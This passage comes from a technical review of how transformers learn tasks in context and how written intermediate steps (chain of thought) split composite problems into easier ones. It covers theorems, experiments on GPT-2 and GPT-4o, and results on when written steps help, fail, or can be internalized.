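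Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers in each setting and could then predict the outputs of transformers trained on linear regression, classification and a simplified version of the Markov task. For regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance on average. It describes which strategy the network's behaviour resembles but not which circuits produce that behaviour, so it is compatible with the race that Gibson and colleagues found.

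Strategies can also help each other develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network whose final strategy combines stored knowledge with information from the context. In-context learning appears during training and later fades, and the paper suggests that it emerges only because it develops together with the strategy that replaces it.

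There is some evidence that task recognition and task learning also compete in language models. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both abilities during pre-training and found that few-shot performance was worse when the competition between them was stronger. Two small models, combined in a way that adapts to these abilities, outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

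## How can written steps split a hard in-context problem into easier ones?

If the prompt for a composite task shows only inputs and final outputs, the model has to work out all the component functions at once. Examples that also show the intermediate values can turn the task into several smaller problems.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularised prompts whose examples include worked reasoning. Given these prompts, sufficiently large models wrote out their own reasoning for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Written steps give a model more computation, and the steps in the examples also give it extra data about the task. In *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought* (2023), Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues worked out how a transformer could use that data to learn each step separately.

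Hahn and Goyal (2023) made the basic argument slightly earlier, in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*. They consider an ideal predictor of text that a grammar builds from reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital. They prove an upper bound on the predictor's errors in a few-shot task, and this bound rises with the length of the task's description in that grammar. If the task applies two functions in turn, the bound for a direct answer depends on the descriptions of both. If the examples include the intermediate value, the bound for each written value depends on only one function, because the predictor can ignore the other. Putting the intermediate value after the answer, as an explanation, doesn't help, because the predictor must still apply both functions to produce the answer. Small transformers that Hahn and Goyal trained on artificial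 text also did best when the intermediate value came first. Li and colleagues add a description of what attention would have to do, which Hahn and Goyal's theorem doesn't cover.

### Three ways to present the task

Li and colleagues use a small neural network, the target network, as the function to be learned from the prompt. In most of their experiments it takes an input *x* of *d* numbers, computes *k* hidden values and combines them into one output:

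s = max(0, Wx),  y = v · s

Each prompt uses newly drawn weights *W* and *v*, and a transformer has to predict the output for a new *x*. The first step is to compute *s*, and the second is to compute *y*.

They compare three set-ups. In an example that shows the difference, the target network has two inputs, one hidden value s = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) and the output y = 3s. The query is (2, 1).

| Set-up | Examples in the prompt | What the model writes |
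|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 6 | 12 |
| Steps shown | (1, 0) → 1 → 3 and (0, 1) → 2 → 6 | 12 |
| Steps written | (1, 0) → 1 → 3 and (0, 1) → 2 → 6 | 4, then 12 |

The paper calls the three set-ups ICL, CoT-I and CoT-I/O. With steps shown, the model has the hidden values of the examples but must carry out both steps on the query in one forward pass. With steps written, it first writes the query's hidden value, 4. That value is added to the prompt, and the model runs again to produce 12. Comparing the first two set-ups shows what the extra data contributes, and comparing the last two shows what the extra passes contribute.

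The second comparison does not fully isolate the effect of writing steps. Li and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each set-up, and only the model that writes its steps received feedback on the hidden values during training. Its training prompts always contained the correct earlier values. At test time it has to use the values it produced itself, so a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

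### How the theorem works

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with suitable weights can learn a target network of any depth from examples if it writes out each step. If the target network has *L* steps, the value after step ℓ is

sₗ = φ(Wₗ sₗ₋₁),  φ(z) = max(αz, z)

where s₀ is the input *x*. The function φ leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by α, a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. To write the value for step ℓ, the transformer does the following:

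1. It filters the prompt, keeping only sₗ₋₁ and sₗ from each example and the latest value from the query. Everything else becomes zero.
2. It undoes φ by dividing the negative numbers in sₗ by α. Each entry of sₗ is now the output of an ordinary linear regression on sₗ₋₁.
3. It solves these regressions by gradient descent and applies the solution to the query's latest value.
4. It applies φ and writes the result, which joins the prompt for the next pass.

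The transformer can use the same parameters for every pass. In the example above, the first pass keeps (1, 0) → 1 and (0, 1) → 2, finds the weights 1 and 2, and writes 2 + 2 = 4. The second pass keeps 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, finds the weight 3, and writes 12.

To filter correctly, the transformer has to identify which step it has reached. Li and colleagues attach fixed information to each token, including its place in the whole sequence, its place within its example, and a marker that is 1 for the query's tokens and 0 for the rest. Suppose the prompt has three examples of a two-step target network and the model has just written the query's hidden value. The sequence then has 11 tokens, nine from the examples and two from the query.

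A head that attends equally to every token and averages the markers gets 2/11. To turn this fraction into a count, the network also needs the length of the sequence. Another head attends to each position in proportion to its number, so the average position is (2 × 11 + 1)/3 = 23/3. A feedforward block can calculate 11 from this. Multiplying 2/11 by 11 gives 2, so the model is on step 2. It keeps the second token of each example as an input and the third as an output, and feedforward blocks set the other tokens to zero. The whole procedure takes seven layers, however many examples there are.

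The theorem takes the regression part as given. It assumes a component that can already run *T* steps of gradient descent on a linear regression prompt, as earlier constructions with attention layers can. The number of steps needed is of order

T ~ κ² log(1/ε)

where ε is the error allowed in the final output. The condition number κ measures how unevenly the inputs to a step are spread out, by comparing the directions in which they are largest and smallest. If κ rises from 3 to 10, gradient descent needs about 11 times as many steps. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the examples say nothing about some directions, κ is infinite, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

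Each pass may add an error of ε/L, so the total after *L* passes is at most ε, up to a constant. That constant could be large, because the weights of one step can magnify an error from the step before. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) find that errors in a related model can either accumulate or be amplified when the model keeps reading its own output.

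The theorem also doesn't establish whether training would produce these weights. The main transformer in the experiments can't be using this exact construction, because it has six layers and the filtering alone takes seven. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) analyses training for a different task, and proves that transformers can learn to carry out several steps of gradient descent by writing them out.

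### Why fewer examples are enough

Suppose the target network has 10 inputs and 8 hidden values. *W* then has 80 weights and *v* has 8, which makes 88 unknowns. In the plain set-up, each example provides one output and therefore one equation, so finding all the weights at once takes roughly 88 examples. (Strictly, the target network has only 80 independent unknowns, because doubling the weights into a hidden value and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged.)

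If the examples include the hidden values, the problem splits into eight regressions with 10 unknowns each and one regression with 8 unknowns. The eight regressions all use the same inputs, so each new example adds an equation to every one of them. Ten examples are enough for all eight and more than enough for *v*. The number of examples needed is therefore of order max(*d*, *k*), whereas the plain set-up needs on the order of *dk* examples.

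| Inputs *d* | Hidden values *k* | Weights to find at once | max(d, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 88 | 10 |
| 10 | 16 | 176 | 16 |
| 20 | 16 | 336 | 20 |
| 10 | 64 | 704 | 64 |

The model still needs about as much information overall. Ten examples that each show eight hidden values and an output contain 90 numbers to fit, about as many as 88 plain examples with one output each. Whoever writes the examples supplies the extra information in each one. Splitting the problem also makes the calculation easier, because linear regressions are simple to solve, while fitting a network whose hidden values are unknown is a nonlinear problem that can be very hard.

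Ten examples are too few in the experiments, because their target networks set negative hidden values to zero. A zero shows only that the weighted sum was not positive. With random inputs, about half of the hidden values are zero, so it takes around 20 examples to get 10 exact equations for each hidden value.

The count for the plain set-up applies only to recovering the weights exactly. A model can make useful predictions with far fewer examples. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on plain examples from target networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden values, which have 2,100 weights. With 100 examples in its prompt, the transformer had an error of 0.17, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. A network of the same shape as the target, trained on those 100 examples, did equally well.

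### Experiments with two steps

Li and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch, called tiny (3 layers), small (6 layers) and standard (12 layers). The larger models also had more heads and wider vectors. For target networks with 10 inputs and 8 hidden values, the small model solved the task with about 60 examples if it wrote its steps. When the models were shown the steps but did not write them, only the standard model solved it. In the plain set-up, with no steps, even the standard model failed with 100 examples. The tiny model was too small to represent even one of the two steps.

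The hidden values in the examples therefore helped the standard model even without extra passes. The small model had the same data but apparently could not fit both steps into one pass. Writing the hidden value removed that limit, because the second step could then use all six layers. When the small model wrote its steps, it needed about 60 examples whether the target network had 4, 8 or 16 hidden values. When the examples showed the steps but the model did not write them, it succeeded only with 4 hidden values, and in the plain set-up it failed at all three widths.

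A shortage of examples can't fully explain why the plain set-up failed, since 100 examples is more than the 88 weights. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the plain set-up more examples of an easier task, with only 4 hidden values. The small model's error stopped falling before it reached zero. The standard model did learn the task, though much less efficiently than with written steps. A large enough model can therefore learn these functions in context from plain examples.

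The experiments also support the max(d, k) rule, at least for narrow target networks. With 10 inputs and written steps, the error fell at the same rate for 4, 8 and 16 hidden values. For 16 hidden values the rule gives 16 rather than 10, but the zeros raise the first step's requirement to around 20 examples, so the first step is still harder. With 20 inputs the model needed twice as many examples, and the two error curves coincided when Li and colleagues divided the number of examples by the number of inputs. The evidence supports this proportionality but not the exact count, since 60 is well above both 10 and 20.

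With 64 hidden values, 100 examples were no longer enough. To find out why, Li and colleagues tested the second step separately by giving the model the correct hidden values for the query. The first step was as accurate as before, but the second had become harder. The overall error followed the second step's error, whereas with 4 and 16 hidden values it had followed the first step's. The harder step determines how many examples the whole task needs.

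Judging by number alone, 64 examples should have been enough for the second step. The transformer's error on this step matched that of least squares for 4 and 16 hidden values but not for 64, and Li and colleagues suggest that 64 would require a larger transformer. Poor conditioning may also contribute. All 64 hidden values come from the same 10 inputs, so they are far from independent, which makes the regression harder to solve by gradient descent.

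If the model filters the prompt and then learns one step, it should do about as well on that step as a model trained on that step alone. Li and colleagues trained two more small transformers in the plain set-up, one on pairs of inputs and hidden values and the other on pairs of hidden values and outputs. Each performed similarly to the original model on its step.

### Six linear steps from four matrices

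In a second set of experiments, the target network multiplied a vector of five numbers by six matrices in turn:

y = W₆ W₅ W₄ W₃ W₂ W₁ x

Each matrix came from a set of four that stayed the same throughout training and testing. All four were orthogonal, meaning they don't change a vector's length. Only the choice of matrices varied between prompts, so the transformer could store the four in its weights.

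How much the model has to store depends on how many intermediate results the examples show. If they show the result of every step, the model needs only the four original matrices. If they show every second result, it needs the 4² = 16 products of two matrices. If they show only inputs and final outputs, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible products of six matrices.

| Values written per example | Steps between written values | Matrices to store | Result for the small GPT-2 |
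|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 | Accurate after one example |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | Accurate after one example |
| 2 | 3 | 64 | Accurate after one example |
| 1 (plain) | 6 | 4,096 | Same error as least squares |

One example is enough when the possible matrices are known, because the model only has to check which of them turns the first value into the second. Least squares has to find an unknown matrix and needs five examples for vectors of five numbers. The plain model's error matched that of least squares as the number of examples increased, so it had evidently learned regression instead of memorising the 4,096 possible matrices.

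This is the same as the distinction between recognising a known task and learning a new one. The written steps made the list of possible functions short enough to memorise. This also means filtering can work with different ways of solving a step. The theorem uses gradient descent, but a model that gets each matrix right from a single example must be recognising the matrix.

The model that wrote all six values also learned fastest. Its error after one example dropped suddenly twice, at about 15,000 and 25,000 training iterations. Li and colleagues measured its accuracy on each step separately, again supplying the correct earlier values. The first drop came from steps 2 to 6 and the second from step 1. They conclude that the model learns to predict each step independently. But five of the six steps improved at the same time, which suggests that the model uses a shared mechanism for those five.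 That would make sense, since every step uses the same four matrices.

### Evidence for filtering

To test directly for filtering, Li and colleagues replaced the values that should be irrelevant with random numbers. When the model had to predict the result of step 4, for instance, each example kept only the results of steps 3 and 4. For all six steps, the error was the same as with intact examples.

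The same was true for target networks with 10 inputs and 8 hidden values. When the model had to predict the hidden values, replacing the outputs *y* in the examples with zeros or random numbers made no difference to its error. This is good evidence that the model's predictions don't depend on the irrelevant values. But the test measures only error, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible. The model might not attend to the irrelevant values at all, or it might read them and discard them in a later layer.

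These prompts also make filtering unusually easy. Every example has the same number of tokens in the same order, so a token's position shows which step it belongs to. Reasoning in ordinary text has steps of different lengths and sometimes skips one, so a language model would have to use the content to identify which earlier passages matter for the step it is writing.

Most of the tests used the same kinds of inputs and target networks as training, but Li and colleagues also tested some changes on models trained on target networks with 10 inputs and 8 hidden values. The model that wrote its steps was more robust to noise added to the examples than the plain one. Its error also stayed nearly constant on smaller target networks, as long as these had at least 4 hidden values or at least 6 inputs. The plain model did better on smaller target networks than on full-sized ones, but it never overtook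 the model that wrote its steps.

Li and colleagues note that their subproblems are essentially simple linear regressions, and that longer chains with more varied steps remain to be studied. They also leave open whether models filter first and then learn in context when they write code or solve mathematical problems. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, consider the setting too restricted because it fixes the task and its division into steps in advance. They extend the step-by-step argument to a much wider range of tasks.

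## When do written steps help, and when do they fail?

Written steps can help with much more than linear regression, but only if the model knows or can learn each step and correctly matches the steps in the examples to those the query needs. Results often depend on whether the steps appear in the examples, in the model's output or in both.

### The hardest step sets the difficulty

Yang, Li and Wipf consider any task that breaks into *k* steps, with the steps in both the examples and the output. Each example lists an input z₀, the intermediate values and a final output zₖ. For step *i*, their learner uses only the pairs (zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ) to fit a predictor

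hᵢ(z) = Wᵢ φᵢ(z)

where φᵢ is a fixed nonlinear transformation and gradient descent sets Wᵢ. It then applies h₁ to hₖ in order to the query. If each predictor takes *t* gradient steps, a transformer with *k*·*t* layers can run the whole procedure in one pass. This particular construction therefore needs the steps in the examples but doesn't have to write them for the query.

The total error is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the separate steps:

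error(task) ≤ cₖ Σ error(step i)

Suppose Nᵢ(ε, δ) examples are enough to learn step *i* to within an error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number needed for the whole task is then

N(ε, δ) = maxᵢ Nᵢ(ε/cₖ, δ/k)

As with the two-step target networks, the hardest step sets the number, because every example shows every step. (Since the errors add up, each should strictly stay below ε/(k·cₖ), but the theorem treats *k* as a constant.)

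The result's weakness is cₖ, which measures how much later steps can magnify an earlier mistake. If each later step can multiply the squared error by 4, cₖ is 8 for two steps and 2,048 for six. Splitting a hard step into easier ones reduces the number of examples needed but gives errors more chances to grow.

To test the theory, Yang, Li and Wipf gave GPT-4o ten examples of a calculation on two integers. Each operation changed one integer by adding the other, subtracting it or multiplying by it. The examples showed some intermediate results and hid others, so the hardest step was the longest run of operations between two visible results. The table gives the percentage of calculations GPT-4o got right.

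| Operations in total | Longest step: 1 operation | 2 operations | 3 operations | 4 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 92 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 88 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 8 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 3 |

GPT-4o did better on eight operations with every result visible (56%) than on two operations with the intermediate result hidden (35%). Accuracy still fell with longer chains, from 97% to 56% in the first column. If each of eight steps independently had a 97% chance of being correct, accuracy would be 78%, so the later steps were probably harder, perhaps because repeated multiplication produces large numbers.

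Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, reach a similar conclusion from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. They consider a composite task that never occurred in training but whose steps all did. With the steps in both the examples and the output, and *N* examples in the prompt, the error is at most

Σ [βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ]

where the sum runs over the steps. The rate αₖ measures how quickly the examples distinguish the right function for step *k* from its rivals, so with many examples the step with the smallest αₖ dominates the exponential part. The term εₖ measures how far the real model departs from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and more examples may not reduce it.

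Badly chosen steps can be worse than no steps. Tong and colleagues had a Llama model with 3 billion weights follow a fixed plan for adding seven-digit numbers. When the plan itself required seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, the model did worse than when it answered directly.

### A task that one kind of learner cannot learn without steps

Yang, Li and Wipf prove that their learner fails on some tasks without intermediate steps, however many examples it gets. They use parity functions, which depend on a hidden subset of the input bits. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, the output is the product of the bits in the subset.

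Without steps, the learner has a single predictor built on *K* fixed features. For inputs of *n* bits, its error on the hardest parity function is at least

1/2 − B √(K/2ⁿ)

where *B* limits the size of the weights. This bound is positive whenever B²K is less than 2ⁿ⁻², which is 256 for 10 bits and about 268 million for 30 bits. More examples make no difference, because no setting of the weights would fit every parity function.

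One intermediate step removes the problem. It keeps the relevant bits and replaces the others with 1. If the input is (−1, 1, −1, −1) and the first and third bits are relevant, the intermediate value is (−1, 1, −1, 1) and the output is 1. The masking is linear, so it is easy to learn. The second step always multiplies all the bits, whichever ones are relevant, so a single fixed feature is enough.

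The word "unlearnable" in the paper's title applies to learners with fixed features. An algorithm that solves linear equations modulo 2 can usually find the subset from little more than *n* plain examples. The intermediate values also nearly reveal the subset, because an irrelevant position always contains 1. The result therefore reflects the information that a well-chosen step supplies as much as the benefit of working in steps.

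The masking step did help GPT-4o. With 100 examples and 4 of the 10 input bits relevant, it raised accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 94%. With all 10 bits relevant, masking leaves the input unchanged, and accuracy was 51% without the step and 50% with it. This matches the theory's prediction that a step that copies its input won't help. But the gain was already small with 8 relevant bits, from 52% to 58%, even though in the theory the second step is equally easy to learn for every subset of bits.

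### When some of the examples are wrong

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient-based training can find such weights for a very small transformer, with one single-head softmax attention layer and no feedforward block. Both the examples and the output contain written steps. Each step turns one of a fixed set of patterns into another, and each token in the prompt contains both the input and the output of a step.

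Training proceeds in two stages. First, attention to tokens from other steps falls to nearly zero. Then attention concentrates on the remaining tokens whose input matches the current one, and the model outputs the pattern that most often followed that input. The first stage amounts to the filtering that Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues had built by hand. The matching resembles an induction head, but one layer is enough because the input and output are already in the same token. The analysis simplifies training by keeping the value matrix fixed.

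Because the model goes by the most common result at each step, it can tolerate mistakes in the examples. Suppose there are two patterns, A and B, and the correct path from A is A → A → B. Li, Lu and colleagues give a case in which the examples that start from A take these paths:

| Path | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| A → A → B (correct) | 36% |
| A → B → A | 32% |
| A → A → A | 24% |
| A → B → B | 8% |

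The correct path is the most common one, but 56% of the examples end in A. A model that sees only inputs and final outputs will therefore answer A, and more examples will raise the probability it gives to that wrong answer. A model that also sees the steps writes A and then B, because 60% of the examples go from A to A in the first step and 60% of those then go to B.

With steps, the number of examples required is of order

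log M / (α τ ρ)²

where *M* is the number of patterns in training. The fraction of examples that match the query's input is α, and τ is the probability that an example follows the correct path, for whichever starting pattern makes this least likely. The margin by which the right result of a step beats the most common wrong one is ρ. Halving any of these three quantities quadruples the number of examples needed.

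Written steps don't protect against a mistake that most of the examples share, because the theorem requires the right result to be the most common at every step. The theorem allows some noise in the patterns, and the model can handle new patterns at test time if they overlap enough with the training patterns. In a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, Li, Lu and colleagues found at least one head in each layer that learned the same attention pattern. Their tasks are artificial, and language models may deal with wrong examples differently.

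Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, find that written steps can help even when the most common steps lead to the most common final output, a condition that rules out cases like the one in the table. Both the examples and the output again include the steps, and the learner counts what follows what. If all *T* steps obey the same rule, each example provides *T* observations of it, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. If every step has its own rule, the learner cannot pool the observations, and the number of examples needed is not guaranteed to fall.

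Written steps help more when the steps are noisier. Suppose there are two possible states and each step leads to the right one with probability 0.9. The gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong states is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 after one step and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 after two. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of this gap, so learning from the final outputs of two steps takes about 1.6 times as many examples as learning a single step. If each step is right with probability 0.8, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.36, and the ratio rises to 2.8.

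Wang, Dong and Lei also tested a language model on questions such as which city is the third largest in the second-largest state. Written steps helped in both conditions, but they helped more when the question ranked cities and states by the same measure, such as population, than when it ranked one by population and the other by area.

### Known steps in a new order

Steps in the examples can also help without teaching the model how to carry out any of them. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers with steps in both the examples and the output. They used chains such as A=100, B=101, C=103, in which each letter's value depends on the one before. Here, B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2. The training sequences contained only short pieces of a chain, mixed with irrelevant letters that had random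 values. At test time, the model had to produce a whole chain.

With no examples, the models calculated nearly every value correctly when given the preceding part of the chain, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. One example of the whole chain, with different numbers, usually corrected this. More examples helped little or even reduced accuracy, possibly because longer prompts full of complete chains looked less like the training data.

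Two separate mechanisms seem to be responsible:

- **Order.** Induction heads copy the order of the letters from the example. In the first layer, each comma collects information about the two letters before it. After "A=105,", a head in the second layer finds the comma in the example that recorded A followed by B, and the model writes B next.
- **Values.** At "B=", the model retrieves the value of A and adds 1, a rule stored in its weights. When Yin and Wang replaced a value earlier in the text with a random one, a linear probe at the equals sign recovered it 74–84% of the time if it belonged to the letter that determines B, and at most 12% of the time otherwise.

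This division of labour explains why depth matters. For chains of five letters and training fragments of up to three, a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer produced every test chain correctly. Accuracy was 77% with two layers and one head per layer, 78% with one layer and two heads, and 2% with one of each. The 78% probably overstates the one-layer model's ability, because that model got the order right only 14% of the time on sequences with irrelevant letters. Yin and Wang also prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out both mechanisms.

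Performance was weak when the fragments were less than about 0.3 times as long as the chain and nearly perfect at that ratio, so fragments of three letters could be enough for a chain of ten. Models the size of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large showed the same pattern. The threshold may differ for other kinds of data, but it suggests that examples can extend a model's knowledge to longer combinations only if training has already joined some of the pieces.

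### Examples of the parts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that adding examples of two simple tasks usually made language models worse at a composite task that combines them. They assigned invented symbols to simple operations, such as \* for replacing words with their opposites and # for swapping two words. The query "\* Rich Humble #" requires both operations, and the answer is "Proud Poor". In the main experiments, neither the examples nor the output contained intermediate steps.

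Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with examples of the composite task, in random order. Across 12 open models and nine composite tasks, accuracy improved with more composite examples and generally fell with more simple ones. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they chose an operation more often when the prompt had more examples of it. They seem to have matched the query to the examples mainly by its symbols. When Liu and colleagues gave the composite task a different symbol, adding simple examples made little difference.

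Adding steps to the composite examples and having the model write steps too didn't fix the problem. Given "\* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then wrote "Respect Grow". In the second step, it used the wrong examples and applied both operations instead of only the swap.

Liu and colleagues therefore labelled the steps. They rewrote each simple example as a composite one with a gap. An example of opposites, for instance, filled steps 1 and 2 and had question marks for step 3. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models, with 30 examples of each simple task and two of the composite task.

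| Model | No steps | Ordinary steps | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 56.2% | 51.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Labelled steps did better than ordinary ones in 11 of the 12 models. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, gained 15 points from ordinary steps, so more capable models may need less help with the matching. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

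They also prove that the labels can reduce the number of examples needed. This number grows in proportion to the number of steps if the learner treats the composite task as a single function, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps if each example's step is labelled. With 100 possible functions per step, six steps and typical settings for accuracy and confidence, the bounds are about 306 examples without the labels and about 94 with them.

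Training on prompts that start with the simple tasks can produce the opposite result. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to calculate the remainder when b^(aˣ) is divided by 59. If *a* is 2, *b* is 6 and *x* is 3, the intermediate value aˣ is 8 and the answer is 4. Neither the composite examples nor the output showed the intermediate value.

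One group of models trained on prompts that gave examples of aˣ, then of bˣ, and finally of the composite task. A comparison group saw the same kinds of examples, but only one kind per prompt. The first group could usually answer a composite query before seeing any composite examples in the prompt, even for pairs of *a* and *b* that had never appeared together in training. It also made fewer errors than the comparison group on prompts of the same total length.

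In models trained on prompts with ten examples of each simple task and four of the composite task, linear probes could read the intermediate exponent and the value of *b* while the model worked on composite queries. Both were most readable in layers 5 and 6, before the final answer. The probes had much less success in the comparison group. When Lee and colleagues used one pair of numbers in the simple examples and another in the composite examples, the trained models failed, which suggests that they relied on the simple examples. However, the researchers did not use patching to test whether the decoded values affected the answer.

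The strategy depended on the mix of examples. When training prompts had only four examples of each simple task and 16 of the composite task, the intermediate values were easy to read at the first composite query but much less so afterwards. These models apparently combined the simple tasks when they had no composite examples yet, then switched largely to learning from the composite examples.

These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the setups differed. Lee's transformers had trained on about 200 million sequences, and the simple tasks always came first and in the same order. Liu's language models had to work out from shuffled examples which operation each symbol stood for, and that the query combined the operations.

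### Steps in only one place

Asking a model to reason in its output differs from giving it examples that contain steps. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on nine datasets in which the model has to infer a rule from input-output pairs that contain no steps. Accuracy was on average 5.1 percentage points higher when the models answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first, and the gap widened with more examples.

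Written reasoning seems to lower accuracy partly because it separates the examples from the answer. Accuracy generally fell when the models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and it improved when Zheng and colleagues moved the written reasoning in front of the examples, though direct answers were still more accurate. The models were also worse at stating the rule than at applying a rule they had been told. On one dataset they answered 16.65% of queries correctly after written reasoning, but in a separate test they both found the rule and applied it correctly only 5.32% of the time. Some right answers must therefore have come from pattern matching that the written reasoning did not describe. The main comparison included models such as GPT-4o, so the gap between direct answers and written reasoning may be a different size in newer models trained specifically to reason.

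A theoretical result also suggests that extra output steps can do harm. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a model that is trained to estimate regression weights directly, then refines its estimate over several steps at test time. The variety of training tasks determines whether the refinement remains stable, and the number of examples controls how fast the error falls.

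The reverse comparison keeps the steps in the output and tests whether the examples need them too. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that worked examples no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of models such as Qwen2.5-72B on two standard benchmarks. The apparent benefit came largely from formatting. The usual scoring script took the last number in the output as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier, and worked examples led models to finish with the answer. With corrected scoring, prompts without examples did as well or better in most cases. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" also had little effect on accuracy.

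Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from worked examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports a similar trend in models with 7 to 8 billion weights, where prompting for steps helps less as models learn to produce them unprompted. School mathematics is a familiar task with familiar steps, so worked examples add little. When a task uses an invented symbol or a hidden subset of bits, the model can get the rule only from the examples.

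## Can the steps be carried out inside the layers instead?

A model that writes out its steps runs once for every token it writes, so long reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. If the layers could do the same steps internally, one pass would be enough. This works only if some setting of the weights can do the steps in a fixed number of layers, and if training can find it. On some tasks, no such weights exist once the input is long enough. On others, they exist but training has trouble finding them. Training on written steps can solve that problem, even if the model later stops writing them.

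### What fits into one pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that fixed depth limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and that the network stores its numbers with about log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens. Every problem that such a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with *n*, if some of the gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1.

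TC⁰ circuits can multiply two long numbers, sort a list, or count the ones in a string of bits and check whether the count is odd. But complexity theorists generally assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to log *n*. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can evaluate nested true-or-false formulas of every length, or keep track of five objects through every series of rearrangements.

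In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, all modulo a prime. Under the same assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth that answers directly can solve problems of every length only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. A transformer of constant size is enough if it writes out the intermediate results. Modulo 7, for example, it can rewrite (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) as 5 × (4 − 1), then as 5 × 3, and then as 1. Each step takes one simple operation and some copying. In their experiments, three-layer transformers that wrote out their steps were almost always right, while those trained to answer directly typically failed, even with five layers.

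The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, for an input of length *n*, writing on the order of log *n* steps adds little. With on the order of *n* steps, and a small change to how the network rescales its vectors, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. With a number of steps polynomial in *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

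These theorems all describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish how much a 96-layer model can do in one pass on a problem of ordinary size. A chain of dependent steps also doesn't always need one layer per step. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 25 numbers in turn, modulo 7. The obvious method takes 25 steps, but a network can add neighbouring numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar method works for any machine with finitely many states. Each input has a fixed effect on the state, and the network can combine the effects of neighbouring inputs before it has computed the state they act on. It therefore needs only about log *T* layers for *T* steps.

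### Removing the written steps during training

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to do written steps internally. The model first learns to write out every step. The researchers then remove a few step tokens from the training data and continue training until the model performs well without them. They repeat this until only the answer is left. At each stage, the model has to learn to do internally only a small part of a calculation it can already do.

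With this method, GPT-2 small learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers in a single pass with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training on questions and answers did not get it past four-digit numbers. GPT-2 small can therefore do nine-digit multiplication with suitable weights, but ordinary training did not produce them. With the same method, Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved over half of a standard set of school mathematics problems without writing any steps.

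These results don't show where in the network the steps are now carried out. The simplest possibility is that a layer computes each step that was previously written as a token. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of this can happen on a task whose steps form a tree.

### A parity tree with one level per layer

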